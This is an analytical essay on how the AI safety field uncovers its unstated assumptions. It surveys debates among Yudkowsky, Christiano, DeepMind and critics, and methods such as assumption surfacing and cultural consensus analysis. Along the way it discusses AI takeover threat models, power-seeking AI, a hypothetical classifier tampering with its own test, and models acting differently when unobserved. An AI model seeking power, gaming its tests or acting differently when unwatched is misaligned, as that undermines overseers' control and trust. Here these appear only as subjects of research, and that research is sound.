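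Their exchange with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, went the same way. Alexander was surprised that they hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, which is a crux for him. It isn't one for them because they think better AI designs cannot remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. But they had meant people equipped with data, training and software, and had argued at length that human ability is not biologically fixed.

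This helps explain why double cruxes are so hard to find, since each side's cruxes seemed irrelevant to the other. The two sides may still be able to learn from each other. Narayanan and Kapoor say they held eight to ten moderated conversations in a year, and that these have worked much better than written rebuttals. The joint essay also came out of conversations.

The central claim of *AI as Normal Technology* is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, through a long causal chain that gives society many chances to intervene. Its authors report that many readers, including people in charge of AI strategy at companies, already held this view implicitly and found it almost too obvious to state. The essay may therefore have made some readers aware of a premise they already held. The only evidence is the authors' impression of their own audience, and people who disliked the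 essay were presumably less likely to write and say that they had always thought so.

One commenter on the joint essay asked each side what evidence in the next two or three years would most change its mind. An adversarial collaboration would have settled that question first. The two teams said they were still developing measures to distinguish their two futures, so they had no agreed test ready when the mathematical results arrived.

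### Two lists from 2022

People inside AI safety have also listed their agreements. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of 43 numbered points on why he expected AGI to end in disaster. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" with 19 agreements, followed by 27 disagreements that he mostly stated without argument.

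Christiano agreed that AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that AI systems will ultimately be "wildly superhuman", and that no current plan for alignment is very likely to work without a lot of revision. Several of his agreements are criticisms of people outside the field. For example, he thought the wider intellectual world greatly overestimates how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition. He expected this to take years, and possibly only months. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that Christiano went on a podcast in November 2026 to warn about how fast AI is now advancing.

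In some of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano separated claims that Yudkowsky had treated as one. He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Someone who accepts only the first claim can still expect ordinary research to make progress. A later reader credited Christiano's post with correcting a common picture of the debate as one between a united "safety" camp and the optimists. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces the dispute to three sources: how suddenly AI will improve, whether methods like today's could align it, and what kinds of argument people should listen to.

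Later in 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through each of the 43 points and recorded the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system towards a goal does not guarantee that it will adopt that goal. They mostly rejected Yudkowsky's claim that someone must use AI for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. They were split on whether countries or companies could cooperate to avoid building AGI.

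The team found a flaw in its method. People often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and many such answers became "mostly agree" or "unclear". For instance, Yudkowsky argues that some problems will appear first in situations where failure is catastrophic. One respondent called this "misleadingly true", because researchers can create similar problems in safe settings beforehand. The team concluded in its write-up that it would have been better to ask for two ratings, one for the statement and one for its implications. In a later review, the write-up's author still hoped somebody would run that version, and reported that no other group seemed to have repeated the survey.

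Two ratings would have helped with the 2025 list too, since Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that alignment is unsolved without drawing the *AI 2027* team's conclusion. The difference also exists among safety researchers. Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in an interview that the arguments for catastrophic misalignment make it plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that none is a particularly compelling case that it happens by default.

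The two 2022 lists are not independent, because several DeepMind respondents explained their answers by citing Christiano's numbered disagreements. Still, both lists include a premise that is missing from the eleven points of 2025, that human ability is not a natural ceiling or stopping place for AI. Every DeepMind respondent who commented on this premise agreed with it, and one guessed that it might be a major source of disagreement with other machine learning researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute it, at least for the many real-world tasks where they think trained people already perform close to the limit of what is possible. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on it, so the two sides could not include it in a joint list.

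## Who first questioned the field's shared assumptions?

Christiano and the DeepMind team were responding to premises that Yudkowsky had already written down. It is harder to notice a premise before anyone has put it into words, and the field's own history is a rough test of whether surveys and crux maps help with that. Four assumptions were once common in AI safety and later came into dispute:

- AI will jump suddenly to superhuman ability.
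- Advanced AI will be a single agent pursuing goals.
- Capable systems tend to become rational agents, whatever they were like at the start.
- The main danger is misaligned AI, as opposed to people using AI to seize power.

If surveys or crux maps are good at exposing assumptions, they should sometimes have reached one of these before any critic did.

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* gives an early account of who questioned the field's assumptions. In notes to their 2019 diagram, Cottier and Shah called a sudden jump in AI capabilities a central assumption of early arguments for AI risk. They thought support for it had fallen significantly in the previous few years, and named writing by Paul Christiano and Katja Grace as a key influence on this shift. They also credited David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, with recently naming "convergent rationality", the idea that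 capable systems become rational agents.

### A sudden jump

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before anyone builds AGI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. Grace's critique, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), came out the same week. It concluded that single advances worth more than about ten years of ordinary progress are rare in any technology, and that there was no compelling argument for treating AI as an exception.

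According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano was reviving some of the arguments that the economist Robin Hanson had made against Yudkowsky ten years earlier, in 2008.

A survey had also recorded this doubt before 2018. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a questionnaire that 170 people answered between November 2012 and May 2013. Respondents assumed that machines could already do most professions at least as well as a typical human, then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Participants in two AGI conferences, the group that expected the fastest progress, gave the two-year jump a median of only 15%. So the field could have learned five years before Christiano's essay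 that AGI enthusiasts mostly thought a jump unlikely.

But Müller and Bostrom's question was too coarse to expose the assumption. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the claim that AGI will emerge suddenly from the claim that it will have an explosive aftermath, which people often discuss together. Müller and Bostrom asked only about the aftermath, while Christiano thought the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes a jump from progress that is continuous but very fast. Asking what will happen within two years can't distinguish the two.

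Nobody seems to have measured the fall in support that Cottier and Shah described. They wrote that it had "apparently" happened and could not say whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined the field. Asking safety researchers the same question every few years would have shown how large the fall was, and following the same individuals would have shown why it happened.

Grace's work is good evidence that mapping can make people take a doubt more seriously. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) complained that the debate had changed few minds and that much of the evidence was found in personal conversations. So she collected the arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress, and the AI Impacts page replies to each, usually listing what would make the argument more convincing. For example, one argument is that AI will improve AI in a feedback loop. The page replies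 that such loops are common but rarely go fast or far enough to dominate the world, though quantitative models suggesting very fast growth would strengthen the argument. Forecasters now build models of this kind, including the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

Grace's list is close to a crux map, and Cottier and Shah thought her writing had influenced opinion. But the list spread an existing doubt, since Grace was already unconvinced by the arguments she collected and Hanson had made his case a decade earlier.

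In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated *Takeoff speeds* directly. Even after that, talking to the participants could correct misunderstandings of the dispute. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as the leading gradualist, but its author learned only by talking to him that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### An agent or a tool

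Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early challenge to the assumption that advanced AI will be an agent. In 2011 he was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. On 10 May he spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the institute's work. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call. The transcript, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, includes their emails from the following week.

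Karnofsky asked what would have to be true for the institute's research to matter. One requirement was a "hard takeoff", an almost overnight leap to superintelligence. Another, which he called "one more assumption you have to make", was that the leap would come from a computer rewriting its own code. He suggested that a program could instead work like Google Maps, calculating what would follow from each possible action and reporting the answer without acting on it. Such a program might still appear overnight, he wrote, just as computers overtook people at arithmetic without rewriting their own code.

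Tallinn thanked Karnofsky for a scenario he "hadn't even considered". A day later, Tallinn divided it into three cases. The reporting program might be too weak to count as a takeoff, it might use its predictions to improve itself, or it might be able to improve itself but not do so. He thought a self-improving program was more likely than one that only reported, because it would be easier to build. He also warned that someone could turn a reporting program into an agent by connecting it to a simple program with a goal. Karnofsky disagreed about which would be easier to build, and within a week both had given reasons for their positions.

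Of the early exchanges, this one best supports the idea that bringing opponents together exposes assumptions. It resembles a double crux, six years before CFAR published the method, and Tallinn proposed spending a day going through the evidence to see if their estimates would move closer. But Karnofsky had his objection before the conversation, and he mentioned that some people called such a system "Oracle AI". Tallinn therefore learned of a premise that others had probably already noticed.

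Karnofsky's case also rested on an assumption of its own, that AGI was unlikely to come from trial and error. He based this partly on chess, where the best programs had come from people writing the right algorithm rather than from programs that started with only the rules. AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, weakened that argument in 2017.

A year after the call, Karnofsky (2012) made the objection public in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, who had read a draft and commented that the complaints were either correct, or mistaken but not clearly answered in the institute's writing. Muehlhauser put the point about "tool" AI in the second group, so insiders may have had an answer that they had never properly written up. Yudkowsky then wrote one, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute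 Objection 2*, a reader proposed discussing each objection separately, because the critique was so long that the debate was hard to follow. This was a small step towards mapping the dispute that Karnofsky had started.

The question did not appear in surveys until later. In January 2011, four months before the call, Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence for their *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, who would build it, how good or bad the consequences would be, and how closely it would resemble the human brain, but not whether it would pursue goals of its own.

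Cottier and Shah's diagram included that question in August 2019. They cited *Reframing Superintelligence*, a January 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services. In 2020 Clarke and colleagues asked safety researchers separate questions about one hostile system and about many. Field later asked directly whether future AIs will be tools without their own goals.

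### Converging on rationality

Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, asked whether AI systems become more rational as they become more intelligent, meaning that they pursue a goal by whatever means would work. For example, a program that sorts pictures into categories could get a perfect score by tampering with the test so that all the pictures belonged to one category. Ordinary systems do not seem to try this even when they can, and Krueger doubted that greater capacity alone would make them start.

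Krueger notes that Steve Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that AI systems would become more rational over time. Krueger objected that this argument assumes the system starts out rational enough to want to become more so, a premise that had gone unexamined.

Krueger arrived at the premise of convergent rationality through something like a search for cruxes. He had talked to many people, including MIRI sympathisers and mainstream machine learning researchers, and found it hard to identify concrete disagreements that did not come down to values, timelines or bare intuition. He suspected that convergent rationality was an important crux underlying their disagreements. His experience shows that conversations between people who disagree can lead someone to a premise that few had recognised as important. But a crux search should find a premise like this, because the groups were divided on it.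 By Krueger's account, MIRI strongly believed it, while machine learning researchers often thought it confused.

Some readers doubted that anyone held the assumption as Krueger described it. One had never seen anyone argue for it, and thought the real worry was that people would build goal-seeking systems, on purpose or by mistake. If so, the case for AI risk does not need the premise Krueger named. Another reader thought that even a 1% chance of convergent rationality would have most of the practical implications of its being true, so questioning it might change little.

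The essay appeared by mid-June 2019, and the diagram included a box for the idea two months later. No known survey has included a direct question about it. The closest is Field's question on self-preservation, which covers whether that one drive would emerge, not whether systems become more rational in general.

### People who seize power

The idea that machines themselves would take over appeared in a survey long before the AI safety field existed. Müller and Bostrom describe AI researcher Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Respondents who were more afraid of a government with such machines had no obvious way to say so.

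In 2009, researchers came closer when they surveyed participants at an AGI conference. AI Impacts reports that participants estimated the probability of a negative social impact if an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company built the first AGI able to pass the Turing test. The question considered who would build AGI two years before Karnofsky raised the danger with Tallinn. But only 21 people responded, and a respondent could expect worse results from the military either because its officers would misuse the system or because they would be careless about controlling it.

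On 13 May 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that an AI that only reported would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a program with a bizarre goal. Tallinn agreed that this was possible, but grouped it with other existential risks, such as runaway biotechnology. He thought research on friendly AI could do little once such a system existed, though it might help by getting a friendly AI built first. They had stated the premise, but the rest of their exchange focused on how AI might improve itself.

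When a reader pointed out that the 2019 diagram did not cover misuse, one of its makers replied that its scope partly reflected personal interest. He also thought that the literature on catastrophic misuse was probably too small for a similar map to gain traction, and that people might first need to lay out the best arguments. The reader agreed that a map would be less interesting where "fewer disagreements have been revealed". On this view, mapmakers need critics to dispute a premise before there is much to map.

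The reader also suggested that people overlooked the assumption because writers often use the general term "AI x-risk" (short for existential risk) while discussing only accidents, so their audience may never learn that there are other kinds. This comment is a sign that a map can help in an unplanned way, by prompting readers to point out what it lacks.

In August 2020 Clarke and colleagues asked safety researchers about deliberate misuse, and they rated it about as likely as the other scenarios listed. This was evidence that researchers took the danger more seriously than the literature suggested. The 2026 Summit survey found strong support for more work on human takeover, but only after widely read memos had argued for it.

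### The dates side by side

| Assumption | Earliest known critic | Earliest known survey or map | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Hanson, 2008 | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Critic, by about four years |
| Single goal-directed agent | Karnofsky, May 2011 | Cottier and Shah's diagram, August 2019 | Critic, by eight years |
| Convergence on rational agency | Krueger, June 2019 | Cottier and Shah's diagram, August 2019 | Critic, by two months |
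| Misaligned AI as the main danger | Karnofsky, May 2011 | AGI conference survey, 2009 (indirectly); Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 (directly) | Survey by two years, or critic by nine |

Each row gives the earliest known example, which a forgotten essay or questionnaire could change. Publication dates can also mislead about who had an idea first. Grace found that many of the arguments were made in private conversations, and Muehlhauser's comment suggests that some of the institute's answers were too.

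Crux mapping could hardly have come first, because CFAR described the double crux publicly in 2017 and Cottier and Shah drew their diagram in 2019, long after Hanson and Karnofsky had raised their objections. The order of events is stronger evidence against surveys, which researchers had been running since 1972. That evidence is still limited, because there were few surveys before 2018 and they were mainly about when AI would arrive.

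The result also depends on whether an informal argument counts as a method. If Karnofsky's exchange with Tallinn and Krueger's conversations were effectively crux searches, then three of the four rows give much more support to bringing opponents together. But neither followed a procedure that another pair could repeat, and any argument that went well is easy to see as a crux search in hindsight.

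Four cases are also too few to establish a pattern. Even if a critic and a survey or map were equally likely to come first in each case, critics would come first in at least three of the four about 31% of the time. The cases are not independent, because Karnofsky and the diagram each appear in two rows. Two of the assumptions are on the list partly because Cottier and Shah credited particular people with questioning them, which favours critics.

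The table also can't include assumptions that nobody has yet named, which matter most here. Critics may be good at finding assumptions that at least one person already doubts, but no better than surveys at finding those that everyone holds. Because the table lists only successes, it can't show whether this is true.

A map can still be useful when a critic made the point first, if it brings that point to more people. Cottier and Shah drew separate boxes for a sudden jump on the way to AGI and a sudden jump after it, and thanked Garfinkel for pointing out why the difference could be important. They published their map in August 2019, the year before Garfinkel's own *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*.

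## Which methods are designed to find unstated assumptions?

The critics who first questioned those four assumptions did not follow a repeatable procedure. Managers, intelligence analysts and military planners have written such procedures for finding what an accepted plan or conclusion depends on. Anthropologists have a different method, which infers a group's shared beliefs from its answers to a questionnaire.

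### Comparing lists of assumptions

In Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), the management researcher Richard Mason argued that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones. With Ian Mitroff, he turned this idea into Strategic Assumption Surfacing and Testing (SAST), the subject of their 1981 book *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions*. As the University of Cambridge's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* explains, the method has five phases:

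1. The organisers form groups of six to eight people. Members of each group should get on well, but the groups should differ in what they know and in the policy they start from.
2. Each group meets alone and lists the assumptions its policy depends on. It can start by naming everyone with a stake in the decision and asking what it is assuming about them.
3. Each group discards irrelevant assumptions and rates the rest by how important and how certain they are.
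4. The groups present their policies and assumptions to one another and debate them.
5. The groups look for a set of assumptions they can all accept, and build a policy on it.

To judge how important an assumption is, a group supposes that it is false and asks whether the group could still argue for its policy. If so, being wrong about the assumption matters little, according to Kilmann Diagnostics' *Break the Vicious Cycle of Groupthink Using Assumptional Analysis*, which describes a closely related method.

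SAST can bring out agreed premises because each group lists the assumptions its own policy depends on, whether or not anyone disputes them. One group may also list an assumption that another relied on without noticing. But the debate concentrates on assumptions that are important and uncertain. A premise that every group feels sure of will be listed but get little discussion, just as agreed premises get little discussion in a search for cruxes.

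Nobody appears to have published a SAST exercise on AI risk, although rival policies would be easy to find. One group could defend a pause in frontier development, another handing alignment research to AI systems, and a third the gradual spread of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The first group might list the assumption that governments could enforce a pause, and the third that governments would regulate harms as they appeared. All three might also assume, without listing it, that governments will still be able to overrule AI companies.

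Mason tried the original approach in corporate planning, but success there would not show that it works on a research field, because a company has managers who can bring people together and act on the result.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure, the key assumptions check, which one person can complete in an hour or two. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson include it in their handbook of analysts' techniques. It has four steps:

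1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep the premises that the conclusion cannot do without, and describe what might undermine them.

In the second step, analysts list every premise the conclusion depends on, and in the third they must give a reason for each one, even those nobody doubts. They also ask whether a premise used to be true but has become less so, which is useful in a fast-moving field.

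American intelligence agencies used structured techniques like this much more after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. A RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, drew on interviews from 2014 and found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improve analysis. The few relevant experiments were old and had mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment found that comparing competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, but only among people who were not intelligence professionals. None of the experiments the review describes tested the assumptions check itself.

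In their own pilot study, Artner and colleagues found that the minority of intelligence reports that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. This could be because more careful analysts choose to use them. An assumptions check may also leave no trace in the finished report, so a reviewer cannot always tell who did one. They also cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy, where someone argues against the group's view, sometimes made people more confident in what they already believed. Someone who runs an assumptions check and finds an easy answer to every challenge could react the same way.

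### The check applied to AI risk

No one seems to have published a key assumptions check on the argument for AI risk. Carlsmith's six-premise version is convenient for trying one because he has already done part of the second step. The conclusion to write down is that power-seeking AI has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. The table covers the cases in which one premise is false and all the earlier ones are true.

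| Premise | If it is false | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | Nobody can build such systems by 2070 | The danger may only be postponed |
| 2. Incentives | There is little reason to build or deploy them | The risk falls sharply, though a few reckless developers might go ahead |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Safe systems are about as easy to build as unsafe ones | Accidents become rarer, unless developers are careless |
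| 4. Power-seeking | Deployed systems do not seek power on a large scale in unintended ways | AI takes no power for itself, but a few people could use it to rule everyone else |
| 5. Disempowerment | People contain the damage | There is serious harm, but humanity recovers |
| 6. Catastrophe | Permanent loss of power is not an existential catastrophe | Everything in the first five premises could happen without ruining the long-term future |

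Negating premise 4 reveals the assumption that Karnofsky questioned in 2011, that misaligned AI is the main danger.

Negating premise 6 shows that the argument also needs a less familiar assumption, that people who kept control would make something good of the future. Carlsmith counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so premise 6 depends on how a future that people control compares with one that AI systems control. If, for illustration, the first is worth 100 and the second 5, losing control destroys 95% of the value. But if people would have filled their future with tyranny, war and cruelty to animals, it might have been worth only 10, and losing control would destroy half its value, or none if it would have been worth 5.

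An AI takeover that killed everyone would be an atrocity however people would have used their future. But the claim that a takeover would also lose most of the future's value depends on the premise that people would otherwise have used that future well. This premise also affects what to work on, because if people might well waste the future, helping them use power better could matter as much as helping them keep it.

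The premise that a human-controlled future would be worth something is probably widely shared. Kokotajlo and Thorstad, at opposite ends of the debate, both gave premise 6 a probability of 98%, which would be hard to justify if they expected such a future to be worthless. Carlsmith's doubts about premise 6 concerned how good an AI-run future might be, not how bad a human-run one might be.

The check states a premise that the six steps leave out, but some people in the field had already begun to question it. One voter in CaML's polls, for example, saw no link between AI that serves its users' goals and a ban on factory farms. The check also relied on someone noticing that premise 6 contains a comparison, and a person who had never doubted human control might have passed over the row.

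### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed a longer method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when plans based on existing trends had become unreliable. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps for testing an existing plan:

1. Identify the important assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, meaning those that a plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
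3. Define signposts, which are events that would show that an assumption is weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

RAND calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but this was not important because it could fight the same way alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plan would be in serious trouble if they weren't.

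To find unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look for statements in a plan that reflect a real choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, since no army would aim for the worst. "We will stress offensive operations" is more useful, because an army could sensibly have chosen defence. The analyst asks what the planners must believe about the world to prefer attack, and checks whether the plan discusses what to do if they are wrong. RAND treats even apparent facts as assumptions. Planners most need to find judgements that have "ossified into 'facts'" in the organisation's thinking.

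Researchers found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future fighting concept, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Among the nine examples they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. This may be because planners write down the assumptions they expect someone to question, while the ones they rely on most seem too obvious to mention.

Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such assumptions "load-bearing". Someone planning a romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant may never think to ask whether the guest likes seafood, although the evening depends on it. In an organisation, an explicit assumption can become so routine that people stop noticing it, and then become unchallengeable because everyone accepts it. Dewar recommends showing outsiders a list headed "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which tempts them to add an obvious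 one the planners missed.

The evidence for the method consists mainly of its developers' experience. In late 2000, RAND pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. According to Dewar, a typical application finds at least one or two important and vulnerable assumptions that nobody had stated. These reports come from people who sell the method, and there is no comparison with similar organisations that did not use it. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

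No published application to AI safety is known, but the field has plans that would suit the method. The 2026 Summit's points of consensus included the claim that the field is short of talented people, not money. That claim affects where the field puts its resources, so a RAND analyst would ask what must be true of the future for it to be right. One answer is that new recruits will have time to become useful before AI systems can do most of the research. If they don't, the field may run short of computing power, which money can buy. The assumption is vulnerable because the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies slow down.

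Attendees had enough information to notice this, because the Summit also left open whether handing alignment research to AI systems is a real plan. A signpost would be safety teams getting more from extra computing power than from extra staff, and a hedging action would be reserving computing power in advance.

### Recovering a lost answer key

Cultural consensus analysis estimates what a community believes about a subject and which members know the subject best, when researchers start out knowing neither. Anthropologists might use it to study beliefs about medicinal plants, for example. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to make both estimates at once. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers people gave.

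The simplest version uses true-or-false questions. Each person has a competence, D, which is the probability that they know the community's answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess, and have a 50% chance of matching it. Two people both know the answer with probability D₁ × D₂, and then their answers must match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and their answers match half the time. The overall probability of a match, M, is therefore:

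M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2, which rearranges to D₁D₂ = 2M − 1

A researcher can observe how often people match but not how competent they are. With three people, there are three equations for three unknowns.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara answer 100 questions. Ann and Ben match on 74, Ann and Cara on 70, and Ben and Cara on 65. The products of each pair's competences are therefore 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the two products that include Ann and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. This is the square of Ann's competence, so her competence is 0.8. The same method gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.5 for Cara.

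The researcher can now weight each person's answers by competence. Someone with competence D is right with odds of (1 + D) to (1 − D), so the odds are 9 to 1 for Ann, 4 to 1 for Ben and 3 to 1 for Cara. If Ann answers "true" to a question and the others answer "false", the odds are 4 × 3 to 9 in favour of "false", a probability of about 57%. An unweighted count would have made "false" seem much more certain. If Ann and Ben say "true" and only Cara says "false", the probability of "true" is 92%.

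With larger groups, researchers put the agreement between every pair of people into a matrix and estimate each person's competence from its main pattern. According to the abstract of *Culture as Consensus*, as few as four people can be enough in familiar subjects. The basic model assumes the group has a single set of shared answers, but *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) uses a version that allows several.

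The method has an advantage over a search for cruxes because it keeps questions that everyone answers the same way. But it cannot show whether a shared belief is true. If everyone in the group changed their answer to one question from "true" to "false", every pair that had matched would still match, so the model would give each person the same competence as before, and only the recovered answer would change. If the shared belief is false, a researcher who correctly rejects it will look less competent. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) also notes that these models assume the consensus answer is correct.

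The method also cannot find a belief that no question touches. If none of the 100 questions asked whether people would use the future well, the answers would not reveal that Ann, Ben and Cara all assumed people would.

Researchers have used the method to study opinions about AI among the general public (*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, 2024), but not among safety researchers. AE Studio's published answers from alignment researchers would be a good place to start, since they cover many statements. CaML's panel would be less suitable because CaML chose statements that it expected to divide people. Analyzing AE Studio's answers with this method could show whether the field has one set of shared beliefs or several, and which members hold the most of those beliefs.

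### Using language models

Language models can help list premises, and Koçak and colleagues have already used them to reconstruct podcast guests' arguments about AI. Claude and a DeepSeek model independently broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and premises, and labelled each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions with the source and wrote the final one. Where the stated premises did not support the conclusion, the models added the missing premises, on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent.

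Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Value judgements made up 16.6% of the premises in the pairs that disagreed, but only 11.1% of the root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on another disagreement. Speakers also tended to leave their values unstated. Premises that people often leave unsaid and seldom dispute, such as the premise that people would make good use of the future, are good candidates for shared assumptions.

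However, the models may have made values look less contentious than they are. A model filling a gap in someone's argument may choose a bland value that nearly everyone accepts, which would seldom conflict with the other side's beliefs. Koçak and colleagues reply that the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which opponents argued directly, also traced the dispute to disagreements about causes and forecasts. That is some reassurance, but participants in that study were mainly looking for events by 2030 that would change their forecasts, which is unlikely to uncover a clash of values.

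In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help two camps of psychologists settle a dispute. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the dispute concerned whether they do so even more when the group shown is also a minority in the viewers' own community. The models extracted the two sides' competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined. In two experiments, people did overestimate more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

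Mellers and colleagues did not run an adversarial collaboration without AI for comparison, so it is unclear how much the models helped. No one appears to have tried the approach on AI risk. It would probably suit a dispute that a short experiment can settle, such as whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest nobody is watching, better than a dispute about the year 2100. It would also miss shared premises, because the models extracted *competing* claims. Researchers could also ask the models for claims that both camps rely on, and have each camp check the list.

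A model trained on a field's writing may repeat the field's assumptions, and its training text will seldom include a premise that the field never writes down. But that text also includes a great deal by philosophers, anthropologists and the field's critics, so the model could raise an objection that few insiders would think of. Which effect is stronger is an open question and probably depends on the prompt. Asking a model to complete a safety researcher's argument encourages it to reason like one, while asking it to attack the argument does not.

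Using several models is only a partial safeguard. Claude, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's models come from different companies, but they probably learned from much of the same public text. Cultural consensus analysis assumes that people answer independently, apart from what their shared culture has taught them, so three models that repeat the same mistake would look highly competent. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies the method to language models. Researchers could similarly add models to a survey of safety researchers as extra respondents. A model that scored as highly as the insiders would be a poor choice for finding what they all take for granted.

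The two human reviewers who checked the reconstructed podcast arguments could not rule out this problem either, because they would not have noticed a missing premise that they also took for granted.

Researchers could use the four assumptions that critics eventually questioned to test whether a model can find unstated assumptions. Today's models were presumably trained on Karnofsky's essay and the notes to Cottier and Shah's diagram, so they could name those four from memory. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before May 2011. Researchers could give it the Singularity Institute's papers, ask which unstated assumptions the papers rely on, and see whether it mentions that an advanced AI might report its answers instead of acting on them.
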